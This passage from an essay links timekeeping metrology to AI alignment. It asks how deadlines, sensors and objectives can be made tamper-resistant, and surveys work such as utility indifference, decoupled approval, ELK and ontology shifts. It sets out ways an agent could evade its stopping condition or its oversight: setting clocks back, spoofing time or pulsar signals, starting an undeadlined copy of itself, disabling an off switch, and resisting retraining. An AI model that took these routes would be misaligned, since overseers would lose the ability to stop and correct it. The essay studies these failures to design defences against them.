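Adding clocks of the same kind therefore does little to reveal an error they share. Panfilo and Arias found such an error in world time in 2009. The average of about 350 clocks was drifting in frequency by roughly four parts in 10¹⁶ per month. Hydrogen masers tend to drift, and BIPM's predictions at the time didn't allow for this. The masers had about 12 per cent of the weight in the average, but they may have caused 40 per cent of the drift.

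A comparison with primary standards revealed the drift. These standards are a small number of caesium devices whose operators measure and correct for every known disturbance. IAG reports that the drift disappeared after BIPM changed its predictions in 2011. BIPM still adjusts the average to match such devices, as its *Establishment of International Atomic Time and Coordinated Universal Time* describes, and now also uses newer kinds of clock. According to LNE-OP's *Optical clocks steering TAI*, an optical clock in Paris calibrated world time for a year up to April 2026, with an uncertainty of about two parts in 10¹⁶.

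Instruments can also share an error that comes from the test procedure. Ten laboratories using ten different makes of analyser would all have found that the Jetta met the limit, because all ten would have tested it on rollers.

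## Clocks, events and physical limits beyond an agent's reach

An evaluator who can't trust the instruments near an agent can look for a reference that the agent can't affect. For example, suppose an agent has the objective "work until time T, then stop" and earns reward for each hour of work, so it gains if T comes late. How well this objective resists tampering depends on what T refers to.

If T is six o'clock on the computer's own clock, the agent can set the clock back an hour and keep working. It can't slow down time, but the objective depends only on a number that the operating system stores. Like the agent that files down the prototype kilogram, it still meets its objective as written.

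T could instead be six o'clock in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the official world time that BIPM calculates from several hundred clocks. Setting back the computer's clock would then hide that the deadline had passed, but would not move it. However, no device displays UTC in real time. BIPM's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) explains that most laboratories learn from a monthly bulletin how far their own version of UTC was from the official one. Computers get their time from these versions by network or satellite, and an agent may be able to interfere with the signal on the way. *Unlocking the hidden potential of pulsar astronomy* (Kaur, Hobbs and colleagues, 2025) lists jamming, hacking and spoofing (sending counterfeit signals) among the weaknesses of satellite navigation, which also distributes time.

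People can also change which moment an official time refers to. Each of the 27 leap seconds added since 1972 delayed every subsequent UTC deadline by one second. 罗 reports that before the General Conference voted to end leap seconds, recent changes in the Earth's rotation had raised the possibility of removing a second for the first time. An agent would gain little from one second, but a deadline in official time depends on what officials decide.

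The objective could be to stop an hour after some event, with the hour written as 33,093,474,372,000 caesium periods so that no vote can change its length. The agent can't change the caesium atom's natural frequency, but it may be able to stop the counter or change the event. If the count begins when the agent's program starts, restarting the program begins a new hour. The opening of a stock exchange would be a safer event, though somebody still has to record when it happened.

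None of these references ensures that the agent really stops. It could shut down on time after starting a copy of itself that has no deadline.

### A deadline needs a place

A count of caesium periods also has to specify where the atom is, because under general relativity a clock's rate depends on its motion and the gravity around it. BIPM's document explains that the second is a unit of *proper time*, the time a clock shows at its own location and in its own state of motion. Caesium clocks on the Earth and the Moon both count correct seconds, but the one on the Moon gains about 56 microseconds a day. An agent that must stop after a year's worth of periods would therefore stop about 20 milliseconds earlier, as seen from Earth, if the periods were counted on the Moon.

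An agent could in principle postpone its deadline by moving the clock, but in practice it would gain almost nothing. To make one hour on the clock last two hours on Earth, the agent would have to move the clock at 87 per cent of the speed of light.

A difference of 56 microseconds matters for navigation because light travels 17 kilometres in that time. Space agencies plan to put navigation satellites around the Moon, and finding a position there to within a metre requires times accurate to about a nanosecond. On 15 October 2026 the General Conference adopted a resolution to define an international time scale for the Moon, according to Noovo Info's *Quelle heure est-il sur la Lune?* (2026). Metrologists, astronomers and space agencies still have to agree which scale to use.

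Astronomers already use Lunar Coordinate Time, which is roughly the time a clock would show if it moved with the centre of the Moon but were unaffected by the Moon's own gravity. The alternative is a scale that matches a clock on a reference surface near the ground, where the Moon's gravity slows clocks by about 2.7 microseconds a day. Slides from BIPM therefore show lunar time gaining 58.7 microseconds a day on Earth time with the first scale and 56 with the second.

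If both scales had agreed with Earth time at the start of 1977, they would have been 1.051 and 1.002 seconds ahead of it at the start of 2026, so "midnight, lunar time" would have meant two moments 49 milliseconds apart. The arbitrary choice of starting point matters much more. Lunar time would now be about 70 seconds ahead of UTC unless its designers subtract the difference. Only about 1 second of this comes from relativity. The rest is there because UTC is 37 seconds behind the atomic time scale on which it is based, and that scale is a fixed 32 seconds behind the Earth time in this comparison. BIPM's slides mention one reason to keep the gap, which is that the two times would be hard to confuse.

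In *Lunar Time*, Defraigne, Meynadier and Bourgoin (2025) compare options for a lunar time scale and favour Lunar Coordinate Time. A scale adjusted to match clocks on the Moon's surface would need its own values for lengths and masses to keep the speed of light and the equations of motion unchanged. The Moon's mass would then differ slightly between lunar units and the units used elsewhere, which could lead to mistakes. Some space agencies still consider the adjusted scale more practical.

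CIPM, the committee that supervises BIPM, reworded the draft resolution in June 2026 to make clear that there must be only one lunar scale, even if several organisations realise it (CIPM, 2026). A deadline in lunar time would then refer to a single moment. At first, however, the Moon will have no accurate clocks, so users will have to work out lunar time from clocks on Earth. An agent on the Moon could try to postpone its deadline by interfering with the signal from Earth.

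### Pulses that nobody can slow down

A *pulsar* is a collapsed star that emits beams of radiation as it spins, so regular pulses reach Earth. T could be the arrival of a particular pulse. The Vela pulsar, the brightest at radio wavelengths, spins about eleven times a second, so about 40,300 pulses arrive each hour. No agent can slow it down, because it is roughly a thousand light years away.

Receiving the pulses doesn't take a giant telescope. Kaur and colleagues calculate that a dish 3.8 metres across could detect the four brightest pulsars in ten minutes. In Gdansk, 16 small antennas that pick up six pulsars serve as a "Pulsar Clock". The uncertainty in a pulse's arrival time is about half its width divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. For a pulse that lasts a tenth of a second and a ratio of 8, this gives

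0.1/(2 × 8) ≈ 0.006 seconds

which is accurate enough for most deadlines.

Ordinary pulsars such as Vela sometimes change speed abruptly, which would shift any deadline counted in their pulses. *Millisecond pulsars*, which turn in thousandths of a second, are much steadier. Hobbs, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *A pulsar-based timescale from the International Pulsar Timing Array*, combined observations of dozens of them, some covering more than 17 years. The resulting time scale agreed with BIPM's best atomic time scale to within the uncertainties.

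An auditor could use Hobbs and colleagues' method to check a clock against pulsars. If the clock is wrong, pulses from every pulsar seem early or late by the same amount. If one pulsar spins irregularly, only its pulses are off. If astronomers have misjudged the Earth's position, pulses from one side of the sky seem early and those from the opposite side seem late. The Earth's orbit shifts arrival times by up to eight minutes, so pulsar time can only be as accurate as astronomers' knowledge of the solar system. Hobbs and colleagues did not expect pulsars to make the best atomic time scales steadier within a decade, but considered them a valuable independent check.

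*Pushchino multibeam pulsar search. VII* (2025) describes how an observatory corrected its drifting quartz clock by observing 24 bright pulsars. With only one pulsar, an error in the model of its rotation often looks just like an error in the clock, so the observatory needed as many steady pulsars as possible.

An agent that controls the receiver can still postpone the deadline. It can jam the pulses with radio interference, although this is harder than jamming a navigation satellite because pulsars emit over a wide range of frequencies. It can also feed the receiver a counterfeit signal that runs slightly slow. Astronomers can predict the pulses of some pulsars to within a microsecond over decades, which makes those pulsars good clocks but also lets anyone with the data compute a convincing fake.

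### Replies that cannot arrive too soon

The speed of light limits what even a perfect forger can do. In *distance bounding*, which the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed in 1993, a verifier sends a device a question and times the reply. The signal has to travel there and back, and nothing outruns light, so a reply that takes one microsecond must come from within

299,792,458 × 0.000001 ÷ 2 ≈ 150 metres

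A device can seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but it can seem nearer only by replying before the question arrives. The verifier prevents this by sending a random bit as each question and making the correct reply depend on that bit. A device that replies early has to guess and is right half the time, so its chance of answering all 32 rounds correctly is about one in four billion.

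Physical limits usually give one-sided guarantees. Suppose a processor can read at most 3 trillion bytes a second from its memory, and a program has to read 30 billion. The program can't finish in less than 10 milliseconds, so a timer that shows 1 millisecond must be wrong. But if the program takes 60 milliseconds and the timer shows 12, the limit doesn't reveal the error. Engineers call such a limit the hardware's "speed of light", which gave NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench its name.

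Distance bounding also requires an accurate clock. If somebody slows the verifier's clock to a tenth of its proper rate, a reply from 1.5 kilometres away seems to come from within 150 metres. The verifier can at least keep this clock far from the device it is checking.

A more serious weakness is that the method locates whatever sends the correct replies, which may not be the device in question. If the owner of a distant device copies its secret key onto a cheap computer near the verifier, that computer can pass the test in the device's place.

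US legislators want location checks to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to track chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. In November legislators were considering adding the act to the annual defence bill. The bill had still not been released on 4 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

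Timing a chip's replies over the internet would give only a rough location. A reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, or about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre, where light is slower. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so a chip usually seems farther away than it is. A quick reply to a server in Texas can show that a chip is not in China, but a slow reply could still come from a chip in Texas.

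### Events that nobody can predict

Distance bounding relies on questions that the device can't predict. An unpredictable event can also remove an agent's reason to tamper with its off switch. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. The AI has a reason to disable the explosives first. Armstrong suggests connecting the explosives to a random event X, which is either 0 or 1, and making the AI indifferent to the result.

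Let u be the AI's original utility function. For each possible history up to the event, let U₀ be the utility the AI can expect if X turns out to be 0, and U₁ the utility it can expect if X turns out to be 1. The new function v is the same as u where X is 0. Where X is 1, it is

v = u − U₁ + U₀

Suppose the explosives go off if X is 1, so that U₁ is 5 and U₀ is 100. The correction adds 95 to every outcome in which X is 1, so the AI expects 100 whether X is 0 or 1. Disabling the explosives first would use up 1 unit of utility, making U₀ and U₁ both 99. The correction would then be zero and the AI would expect 99, so it leaves the explosives alone. Under the original function, if X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, disabling them would have raised its expectation from 52.5 to 99.

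Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement to a coin toss because the probability of a quantum outcome stays the same whatever the AI learns. An AI that studied a coin closely enough might predict how it would land. If the AI became certain that X would be 1, the worlds it averages over to calculate U₀ would have a total probability of zero, and the program would have to divide zero by zero, which could cause errors. Armstrong thinks a coin toss in a chaotic environment might also be acceptable.

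The indifference ends once the event happens. If X comes out as 1, the correction adds the same 95 to everything that can still follow, so the AI again prefers to survive, and the explosives must go off before it can act. Until the event, the corrected value of every plan equals U₀, so the AI plans as if X were certain to be 0. This is a serious defect in an off switch, because the AI has no reason to prepare for being switched off, such as by handing over unfinished work. Armstrong also warns that an AI that redesigns itself might keep the correction but defeat its purpose, by placing more value on defecting in worlds where the event never happens.

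All this assumes that the measurement is random. A device could be playing back a list of numbers that its maker chose, and statistical tests wouldn't reveal this if the list looked random. A *Bell test* can rule this out. It uses two stations so far apart that light can't travel between them during a round. Each station receives a random bit as a question and answers with another bit. The stations win the round if their answers differ when both questions are 1, or match otherwise.

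If their answers are fixed in advance, the stations can win at most three of the four cases. To win all three cases that need a match, both must give the same answer to every question, and then they lose when both questions are 1. Their winning rate can't exceed 75 per cent in the long run. Stations that measure *entangled* particles, whose results are linked in a way only quantum physics allows, can win up to about 85 per cent of the time. If the rate stays above 75 per cent over enough rounds, the answers can't all have come from a list fixed in advance, whoever built the equipment.

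In 2025 Gautam Kavuri and colleagues at NIST and the University of Colorado described a public source of random numbers based on a Bell test, in *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage*. In its first 40 days, the source completed 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, producing 512 random bits each time it succeeded. The Bell test doesn't protect the later steps that turn the raw results into the published bits, so several parties keep linked records of those steps. Each record includes a digital fingerprint of the others, so nobody can alter an old entry without leaving a mismatch.

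An evaluator could use such bits to choose which of an agent's programs to time again. If the Los Angeles petrol inspectors had chosen their test volumes this way, nobody could have programmed the chips in the pumps for those volumes. Random bits can also establish the earliest time a file could have been finished. A file that contains the bits published at noon can't have been finished before then, but it may have been finished much later.

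The guarantee covers only how the bits arose, so an agent that can edit the evaluator's copy can still replace them with bits that suit it. A Bell test also needs measurement settings that are independent of the devices, so the laboratory must already have some source of randomness before it can produce more.

### What the agent can no longer affect

An agent can't change the past. A definition of the kilogram that includes a date relies on this. In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Tamsin Leake proposed protecting an entire objective in the same way. In this proposal, called QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), a person receives a file of random data as a "question", spends perhaps a week on it, and stores an answer. Both files are then in the past. The AI's objective is a mathematical expression for what the person would have answered if the file had contained a different question,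 such as what the AI should aim for.

To evaluate the expression, one would consider every program that could compute a world's history, giving simpler programs more weight. In each history, one would find the original question, replace it with the new one, let the history run for a week, and read the answer. Threatening the person afterwards would gain the AI nothing, because the expression refers only to what they would have said that week. The AI would also want surviving records of that week to be accurate, since it needs them to work out its objective. By contrast, the agent that files down the evaluator's copy of the kilogram gains from corrupting the evidence, because it is scored by what the evaluator believes.

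It is hard to write the expression so that it picks out the right person and week. The same file might also appear in a backup, in a simulation, or in some strange world that a short program describes, and the expression has to select the original. Nobody can compute the expression exactly, so the result would depend on how the AI approximates it. Developers also don't know how to train an AI to maximise a given mathematical expression. They train systems with rewards, which arrive through channels that the system may be able to alter.

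Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed *decoupled approval* in 2020 for training with such channels. At each step, the agent independently samples two actions from its current policy. It carries out the first and asks a supervisor about the second. Training then makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the supervisor's feedback.

Suppose the agent works half the time and tampers half the time. Working deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback the system records. If the agent received feedback on the action it carried out, working would earn 1 and tampering 10, so training would favour tampering. With decoupled approval, the agent is tampering half the time whichever action it asks about. The average feedback is

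asking about working: 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

asking about tampering: 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

Working scores higher by 1, the correct difference, so training favours it even though the recorded feedback is badly wrong. Uesato and colleagues also showed that the method works in three-dimensional simulations where agents can tamper.

The error cancels only if tampering distorts every answer equally. Suppose tampering instead changes the feedback to 10 for questions about tampering and to 0 for questions about working. The averages are then 5 for tampering and 0.5 for working, so training favours tampering again.

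Decoupled approval also requires the supervisor to judge an action that the agent hasn't carried out. This is feasible if a person can see from a description that the action is a bad idea. It is much harder in the timer task, because the evaluator usually can't tell how fast a program is without running it, and the program could tamper with the timer when it runs.

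## Pointing an objective at the cause of a reading

A protected clock or a distant pulsar makes a reading harder to falsify, but an agent whose objective is a particular reading still gains if it manages to falsify it. A designer might instead try to build an agent whose objective is the quantity itself and which treats the reading only as evidence. Such an agent could still set the timer to show 6 seconds, but it would gain nothing by its own standard, because its model of the world would still put the running time at 60 seconds.

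AI alignment researchers call this kind of aim an *environmental goal*, because it concerns the world outside the agent rather than what the agent senses.

### An apricot on a plate

*Environmental goals*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes an agent meant to put one apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a video camera and earns reward when a human observer sees an apricot on the plate and presses a button. It could earn the same reward by making cheap fake apricots that fool the observer, taking over the button, or altering the signal between the button and itself.

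A toy problem makes the difficulty more precise. The environment has hidden variables E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ, and the goal is to make E₁ equal to 1, which stands for an apricot on the plate. The agent chooses an action A and receives a complicated percept S, which corresponds to the camera, and a simple reward R. During training, the designers restrict A, for instance to numbers between 0 and 0.5. Within that range, some of the hidden variables stay at zero, and R equals E₁. Once the designers lift the restriction, those variables can change too, and some of their values produce a reward without an apricot. Getting the reward this way is easier than putting an apricot on the plate.

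Suppose E₂ is 1 when a photograph of an apricot hides the plate from the observer. The agent succeeds in placing a real apricot in 80 per cent of its attempts, but could put up the photograph every time. While the photograph is out of reach, an agent that aims for R and an agent that aims for E₁ both earn an average of 0.8 per attempt. Once the photograph is within reach, the agent that aims for R earns 1 per attempt without placing any apricots. The designer wants an agent that uses its new options to place apricots more reliably, but the training rewards did not favour that agent.

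A fair test of any solution must let the agent interfere with all of its sensors. If one camera always showed the plate correctly, an agent that only wanted a certain picture on that camera would put real apricots on the plate and appear to pass. An evaluator who wants accurate readings needs such a camera, but in this test it would hide whether the agent cares about apricots.

Arbital outlines two approaches without testing either. In one, the designers would assume that the environment is a network of variables linked by cause and effect, and identify E₁ as the cause of the reading while the agent is passive and can't disturb the signals. They would then have the agent optimise E₁, even after it became able to break the link between E₁ and its senses.

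The alternative is to teach the agent not to tamper. The designers repeatedly expand what it can do, each time opening an easier way to get R without delivering an apricot. At first they send an extra signal that marks such rewards as fake. Later they switch this signal off and see whether the agent avoids new shortcuts. The agent must also keep getting better at delivering apricots, because otherwise one that had stopped learning would pass the test.

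Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, comments in the same entry that teaching the agent not to tamper is much closer to something people could try with existing software, but he has more hope for identifying the cause. An agent taught not to tamper might learn to avoid only one kind of interference, and only its own. If somebody else started to interfere with the button, Yudkowsky would expect an agent aimed at the cause to be more likely to go on producing apricots. The two agents also differ in the timer task. If a faulty crystal makes the timer show 6 seconds for a 60-second program, an agent that has only learned to leave the timer alone can accept its 0.9 and stop, but an agent that cares about the running time still has a reason to make the program faster.

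### Scoring an inferred state

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes one way to build such an agent, at least in theory. The agent first learns a model q of its environment from h, its history of actions and observations. Its utility then depends on the states that the model infers:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the environment's hidden states, P(z | h, q) is the probability the model gives it, and u_q(h, z) is how good that history would be. The sum runs over all such histories.

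In one of Hibbard's examples, a hidden variable s is either true or false and takes a new random value every fourth step. The agent normally observes s, but it can also switch on a kind of delusion box and choose what it observes. It earns a point when its previous action matches s, so it has to predict s one step ahead. With the box off, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses correctly half the time on the other:

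0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

The agent leaves the box off, because with the box on it loses track of s and scores 0.5. A reward for matching the *observation* would have led the agent to leave the box on, because it could then make the observation match its action every time and score 1.

The agent can find out that s and its observation are different things. If it switches the box on for a step or two, changes what it sees, and switches the box off again, the old value comes back, so something other than the observation must have stored it.

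The argument works only if the model contains something that matches the designer's description of the goal, in this example "the environment variable that is observed". Hibbard admits that a description may match nothing, and expects designers to avoid this by making valid assumptions about the physical world. The environment must also remain partly unpredictable, because an agent that could predict everything would have no reason to keep its sensors working.

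*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reaches a similar result by splitting each state of the world into an inner state and a delusion that alters the reward the agent sees. If utility depends only on the inner state, the agent has no incentive to delude itself. An agent that is still learning its utility function has another way to cheat, though, which is to shift the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy. (Hibbard told the authors that model-based utility functions are different in spirit from theirs.)

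Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea into *belief-based rewards*. An agent that plans ahead can keep a summary of everything it has seen and done, called a belief state, and use it to predict what it will see next. A belief-based reward function takes this summary as its input instead of the latest observation. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, fake diamonds taped over the agent's view would earn the agent no reward, provided its belief state tracks where the real ones are.

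The reward function also has to interpret the belief state correctly. One model might store 90 per cent confidence that the world is in state 1 and not state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might store the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old model would then encourage the opposite behaviour, so an agent that foresees this may have a reason to prevent the retraining. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent which plans as if its model will never change has no such reason, as long as its reward function stays fixed and nobody else reads its model. But if the reward function misinterprets certain belief states, the agent may be able to exploit the error by entering those states.

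Finally, the belief state has to contain the quantity. If a model is rewarded only for predicting observations, training does not reward it for tracking a fact that no later observation could reveal. In the grid, the agent's view clears when it tries to add a fifth fake, so the positions of the real diamonds affect what it may see later. Running time also affects later observations. If the timer shows 6 seconds after a 60-second run, every other clock the agent looks at will have advanced by 60 seconds.

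### Finding the quantity inside the model

These proposals assume that somebody can identify which part of a learned model represents the quantity. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that this is the main conceptual obstacle to alignment. People's values mostly concern things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. Statisticians call these inferred things *latent variables*. A person wants other people, including those they will never meet, to actually be happy, so an estimate of happiness is not a substitute. But these variables belong to the person's own model of the world, and some of them correspond to nothing outside it. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, and it is unclear what a helpful AI should do about this if ghosts don't exist.

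Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and learns from how the person ranks them. In some of these worlds, there is a genocide in a distant country. The person ranks worlds low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves but doesn't notice the genocide in the others, so the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides that go unreported.

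An AI that plans with the person's model of the world may make wrong predictions, but its own better model may not contain the variables that the person cares about.

Examples might be able to replace definitions. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski considers a system that should build bridges. It learns a model of the world by trying to make good predictions, and separately learns from labelled examples which states of the model count as building a bridge. Since this classifier works on inferred states rather than directly on camera images, it should reject a plan to play a video of a bridge in front of the camera.

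But the rule "situations that people labelled as bridge-building in this training set" fits the labels at least as well as the rule the designers intended, and fits them better if anyone mislabelled a situation. Designers normally correct a wrong rule by adding an example that it gets wrong, but they can't do that here because this rule matches whatever label people give.

*Language and Reality* (1987), by Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, discusses a similar difficulty in the philosophy of language, called the *qua problem*. Someone who points at a glass of water and introduces "water" as a name for stuff like that has not yet settled whether "like that" means the same compound, any liquid or anything fit to drink. Kripke's example of the metre largely avoids this difficulty because the speaker specifies the bar's *length* rather than its weight or colour. A set of labelled examples doesn't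 include a word that specifies which property is meant.

As a remedy, Demski suggests asking people about made-up situations, including worlds in which nobody labels anything, where the two rules give different answers. For this to work, the system would have to describe the states of its model in terms that people understand, which is also a hard problem.

### Asking the model what happened

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the same problem with an AI that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. A *predictor* forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast people would like best. Some sequences are too complicated for anybody to follow, and may end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a picture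 stuck in front of the camera. To forecast the camera's view correctly in such a case, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. ARC wants to train a second component, the *reporter*, that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

Trainers can teach the reporter only with questions they can answer themselves, so they would use simple break-ins where people can tell what happened. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these questions. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, so it answers wrongly whenever that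 evidence would fool a person.

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 break-ins for training and misjudge 10 of them. The human simulator copies the mistakes and agrees with all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator agrees with only 9,990. Training that rewards agreement therefore favours the human simulator, which can't detect tampering.

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) call for solutions, says the problem seems especially hard when the AI's model of the world is very different from the human one. Some submissions proposed using the fact that a human simulator contains a prediction of what people will say, which should make it useful for other tasks that need such predictions. ARC's *ELK prize results* points out that the simulator could store the prediction in a scrambled form that doesn't help with those tasks. ARC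 looks for methods that work even in the worst case, so a counterexample like this shows that a bad reporter is possible, not that ordinary training is likely to produce one.

If researchers understood a network completely, they could find the part that tracks the diamond and read it directly. At least one leading team, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has moved away from that ambition. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the team now prefers methods it can test on current models and on safety-related tasks. One of the examples behind this change was Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model recognises that somebody is testing it, in which adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

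Other tools have come closer to ARC's reporter. In December 2025, Anthropic presented Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own internal activity. Anthropic has also trained Claude to turn its internal activity into readable text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder learns to convert its input into a code from which it can rebuild the input, and here the code is text. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activity, but the network may not use the words with their ordinary meanings.

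According to Anthropic, understanding a model's inner workings in plain language makes it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. Scoring an agent by its own belief about a running time requires more than this. A translation tool that is usually right can be a useful monitor as long as nobody optimises against it. If its output became the reward, the tool would be another instrument between the running time and the score, and training would favour whatever internal activity it translated as "the program took 6 seconds".

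### When carbon atoms turn out to have parts

Even if a designer can find the quantity in the agent's present model, the agent may later replace that model. An *ontology shift* is a change of model after which the terms of an objective no longer clearly refer to anything. The usual example is Yudkowsky's *diamond maximiser*, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that is meant to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms.

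An objective defined in terms of carbon atoms works only while the agent's model contains them. This is true even though carbon, like a constant-based definition, doesn't depend on a reference object that could be damaged, and anyone with the right equipment can identify it. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares imagines programmers who write a tool that finds the carbon atoms in the agent's first model. The agent then learns nuclear physics, and its new model consists of protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon in any outcome that the agent considers likely, so all of those outcomes score zero. The agent's behavior then depends on the small probability it still gives to theories in which carbon atoms are basic.

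Suppose this probability is one in a million. A plan that would make 1,000 tonnes of diamond if nuclear physics is right, and none otherwise, has an expected score of zero. A plan that would make one tonne if the old theory is right has an expected score of one gram. The agent chooses the second plan, although that plan will almost certainly produce no diamond.

Definitions of units depend on theories too. The definition of the metre presupposes that light in a vacuum has a single speed. If photons turned out to have a tiny mass, different colours would travel at slightly different speeds, and metrologists would have to decide which speed they had meant. Experiments show that any such mass is too small to matter for practical measurements of length, but the definition can't rule it out.

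### Carrying a goal into a new theory

Peter de Blanc proposed a method for translating an objective from an old model into a new one in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Each model has a finite number of hidden states and gives the probabilities of moving between them and of making each observation. The method searches for a translation between the states of the two models that makes their predictions as similar as possible. A translation may be uncertain, so that a new state corresponds partly to one old state and partly to another. The value of the new state is then the average of the old values, weighted by these shares:

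U_new(s) = Σ (share of old state r in s) × U_old(r)

Consider an old model in which carbon has a value of 1 and nitrogen a value of 0. The new model distinguishes carbon-12 from carbon-14, which bonds like carbon but has about the same mass as ordinary nitrogen and slowly decays into it. Carbon-12 translates into carbon and keeps its value of 1. If the best translation of carbon-14 is 90 per cent carbon and 10 per cent nitrogen, its value is

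0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

The shares are invented, but they show that the result depends on what the old model was good at predicting. Carbon-14 would resemble ordinary carbon if the model mainly predicted chemical reactions, and nitrogen if it mainly predicted weights. Matching predictions therefore gives the same atom different values for reasons that may have nothing to do with why anybody wanted diamonds.

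The method avoids the collapse that Soares describes because it gives every new state some value, even when it shouldn't. If the old model contained ghosts and the new one didn't, the value of "happy ghost" would pass to whichever new states led to the most similar predictions. The translation also couldn't distinguish between two old states that lead to identical predictions, such as a real diamond and a perfect fake. De Blanc recommends studying how people reinterpret their values when their view of the world changes, which might help people build agents that pursue human values.

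Units survive changes of definition more easily because metrologists have much less to carry over. They preserved the size of the kilogram by measuring the Planck constant against the old cylinder, and that one amount fixed all the others, because five kilograms is five times one kilogram under either definition. A utility function over states of the world has no such structure. Agreeing on the value of ordinary diamond doesn't determine the value of carbon-14 diamond, or of an arrangement of matter nobody has imagined yet.

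Even a unit can become ambiguous when theory changes. Chemists and physicists used to express atomic weights on a scale that set oxygen at 16. In 1929 researchers discovered that natural oxygen contains small amounts of two heavier isotopes. Physicists then assigned 16 to the lightest isotope alone, while chemists kept it for the natural mixture, so the two scales differed by about 275 parts per million. Both groups could reasonably claim to have kept the old standard. In 1960 and 1961 their international unions agreed to set carbon-12 at exactly 12 instead, partly because this changed the chemists' published values by only about 40 parts per million.

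Better predictions could not have settled that dispute, because both scales describe every weighing equally well. People settled it by comparing the disadvantages each choice would have for them. An agent with a stake in the result would be a poor judge of such a question. If its objective could be carried forward in two ways, it would have a reason to argue for the one that gave its existing stock a higher value.

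### Kinds that nature might supply

A more hopeful view is that some words refer to kinds that exist in nature and keep their referents whatever people believe. In the 1970s Kripke and the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued this about *natural kinds* such as gold and water. On their account, "water" refers to whatever has the same underlying structure as the samples people call water, even if nobody yet knows that structure. If they are right, an agent told to make more of the same kind of stuff as a sample diamond would have had the same goal before and after the discovery of the nucleus.

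Joseph LaPorte objects in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that scientists often decide such questions rather than discover the answers. Heavy water contains deuterium, an isotope of hydrogen, in place of the common isotope, and animals that drink almost nothing else die. Chemists count it as water, but LaPorte argues that they could have excluded it without misusing the old word. Elements such as carbon have a similar history. Chemists in 1900 could identify an element by its atomic weight or by its chemical behaviour. Both are natural properties, but the discovery of isotopes showed that they could classify atoms differently. In 1923 an international committee chose to define elements by nuclear charge.

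Wentworth himself hopes that an AI will learn human concepts because they are useful for prediction. The word "tree" corresponds to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells an observer something about others. Even an alien or an AI with a radically different model of the world could notice this. The *natural abstraction* hypothesis extends the idea to most everyday concepts. A box of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but someone across the room needs only a few summary quantities, such as temperature and pressure, to predict how the gas will affect them. If very different minds all find the same summaries useful, a designer could expect to find the human concept somewhere in the AI's model.

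*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) provides some evidence for this. It reports that as language models improve, they represent the similarities between things more like vision models do. But the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people had chosen the training data for both kinds of model.

*Half-baked idea*, a proposal on an alignment forum, tries to avoid relying on this convergence. It suggests that people mostly care about things they can easily interact with, such as chairs and animals, so an AI that sees animals through a camera should look for the simplest model of the world that contains the most objects moving as those animals do. This should favor the animals over the pixels that show them, because the world contains many more such objects than the camera's screen ever shows. One reply points out that an AI might find the required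 properties in atoms or in a person's individual cells, and that ruling out such answers would take a lot of communication with people.

Demski's bridge example shows why convergence would not be enough even if it happened. "What people label as a diamond" is a real and predictive pattern, just as "diamond" is, and an AI that deals with people has good reason to learn it. A model that contains both patterns doesn't determine which one the objective refers to.

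Natural concepts can also lose clear boundaries under unusual conditions. In a fluorescent lamp, the electrons have a temperature of around 10,000 degrees while the gas around them stays close to room temperature. An agent told to raise the temperature of a gas might find it easier to heat only the electrons. People rarely need to say which temperature they mean, because the two are equal in most things they measure. An agent that searches widely for easy ways to reach a target is more likely to find the exceptions.

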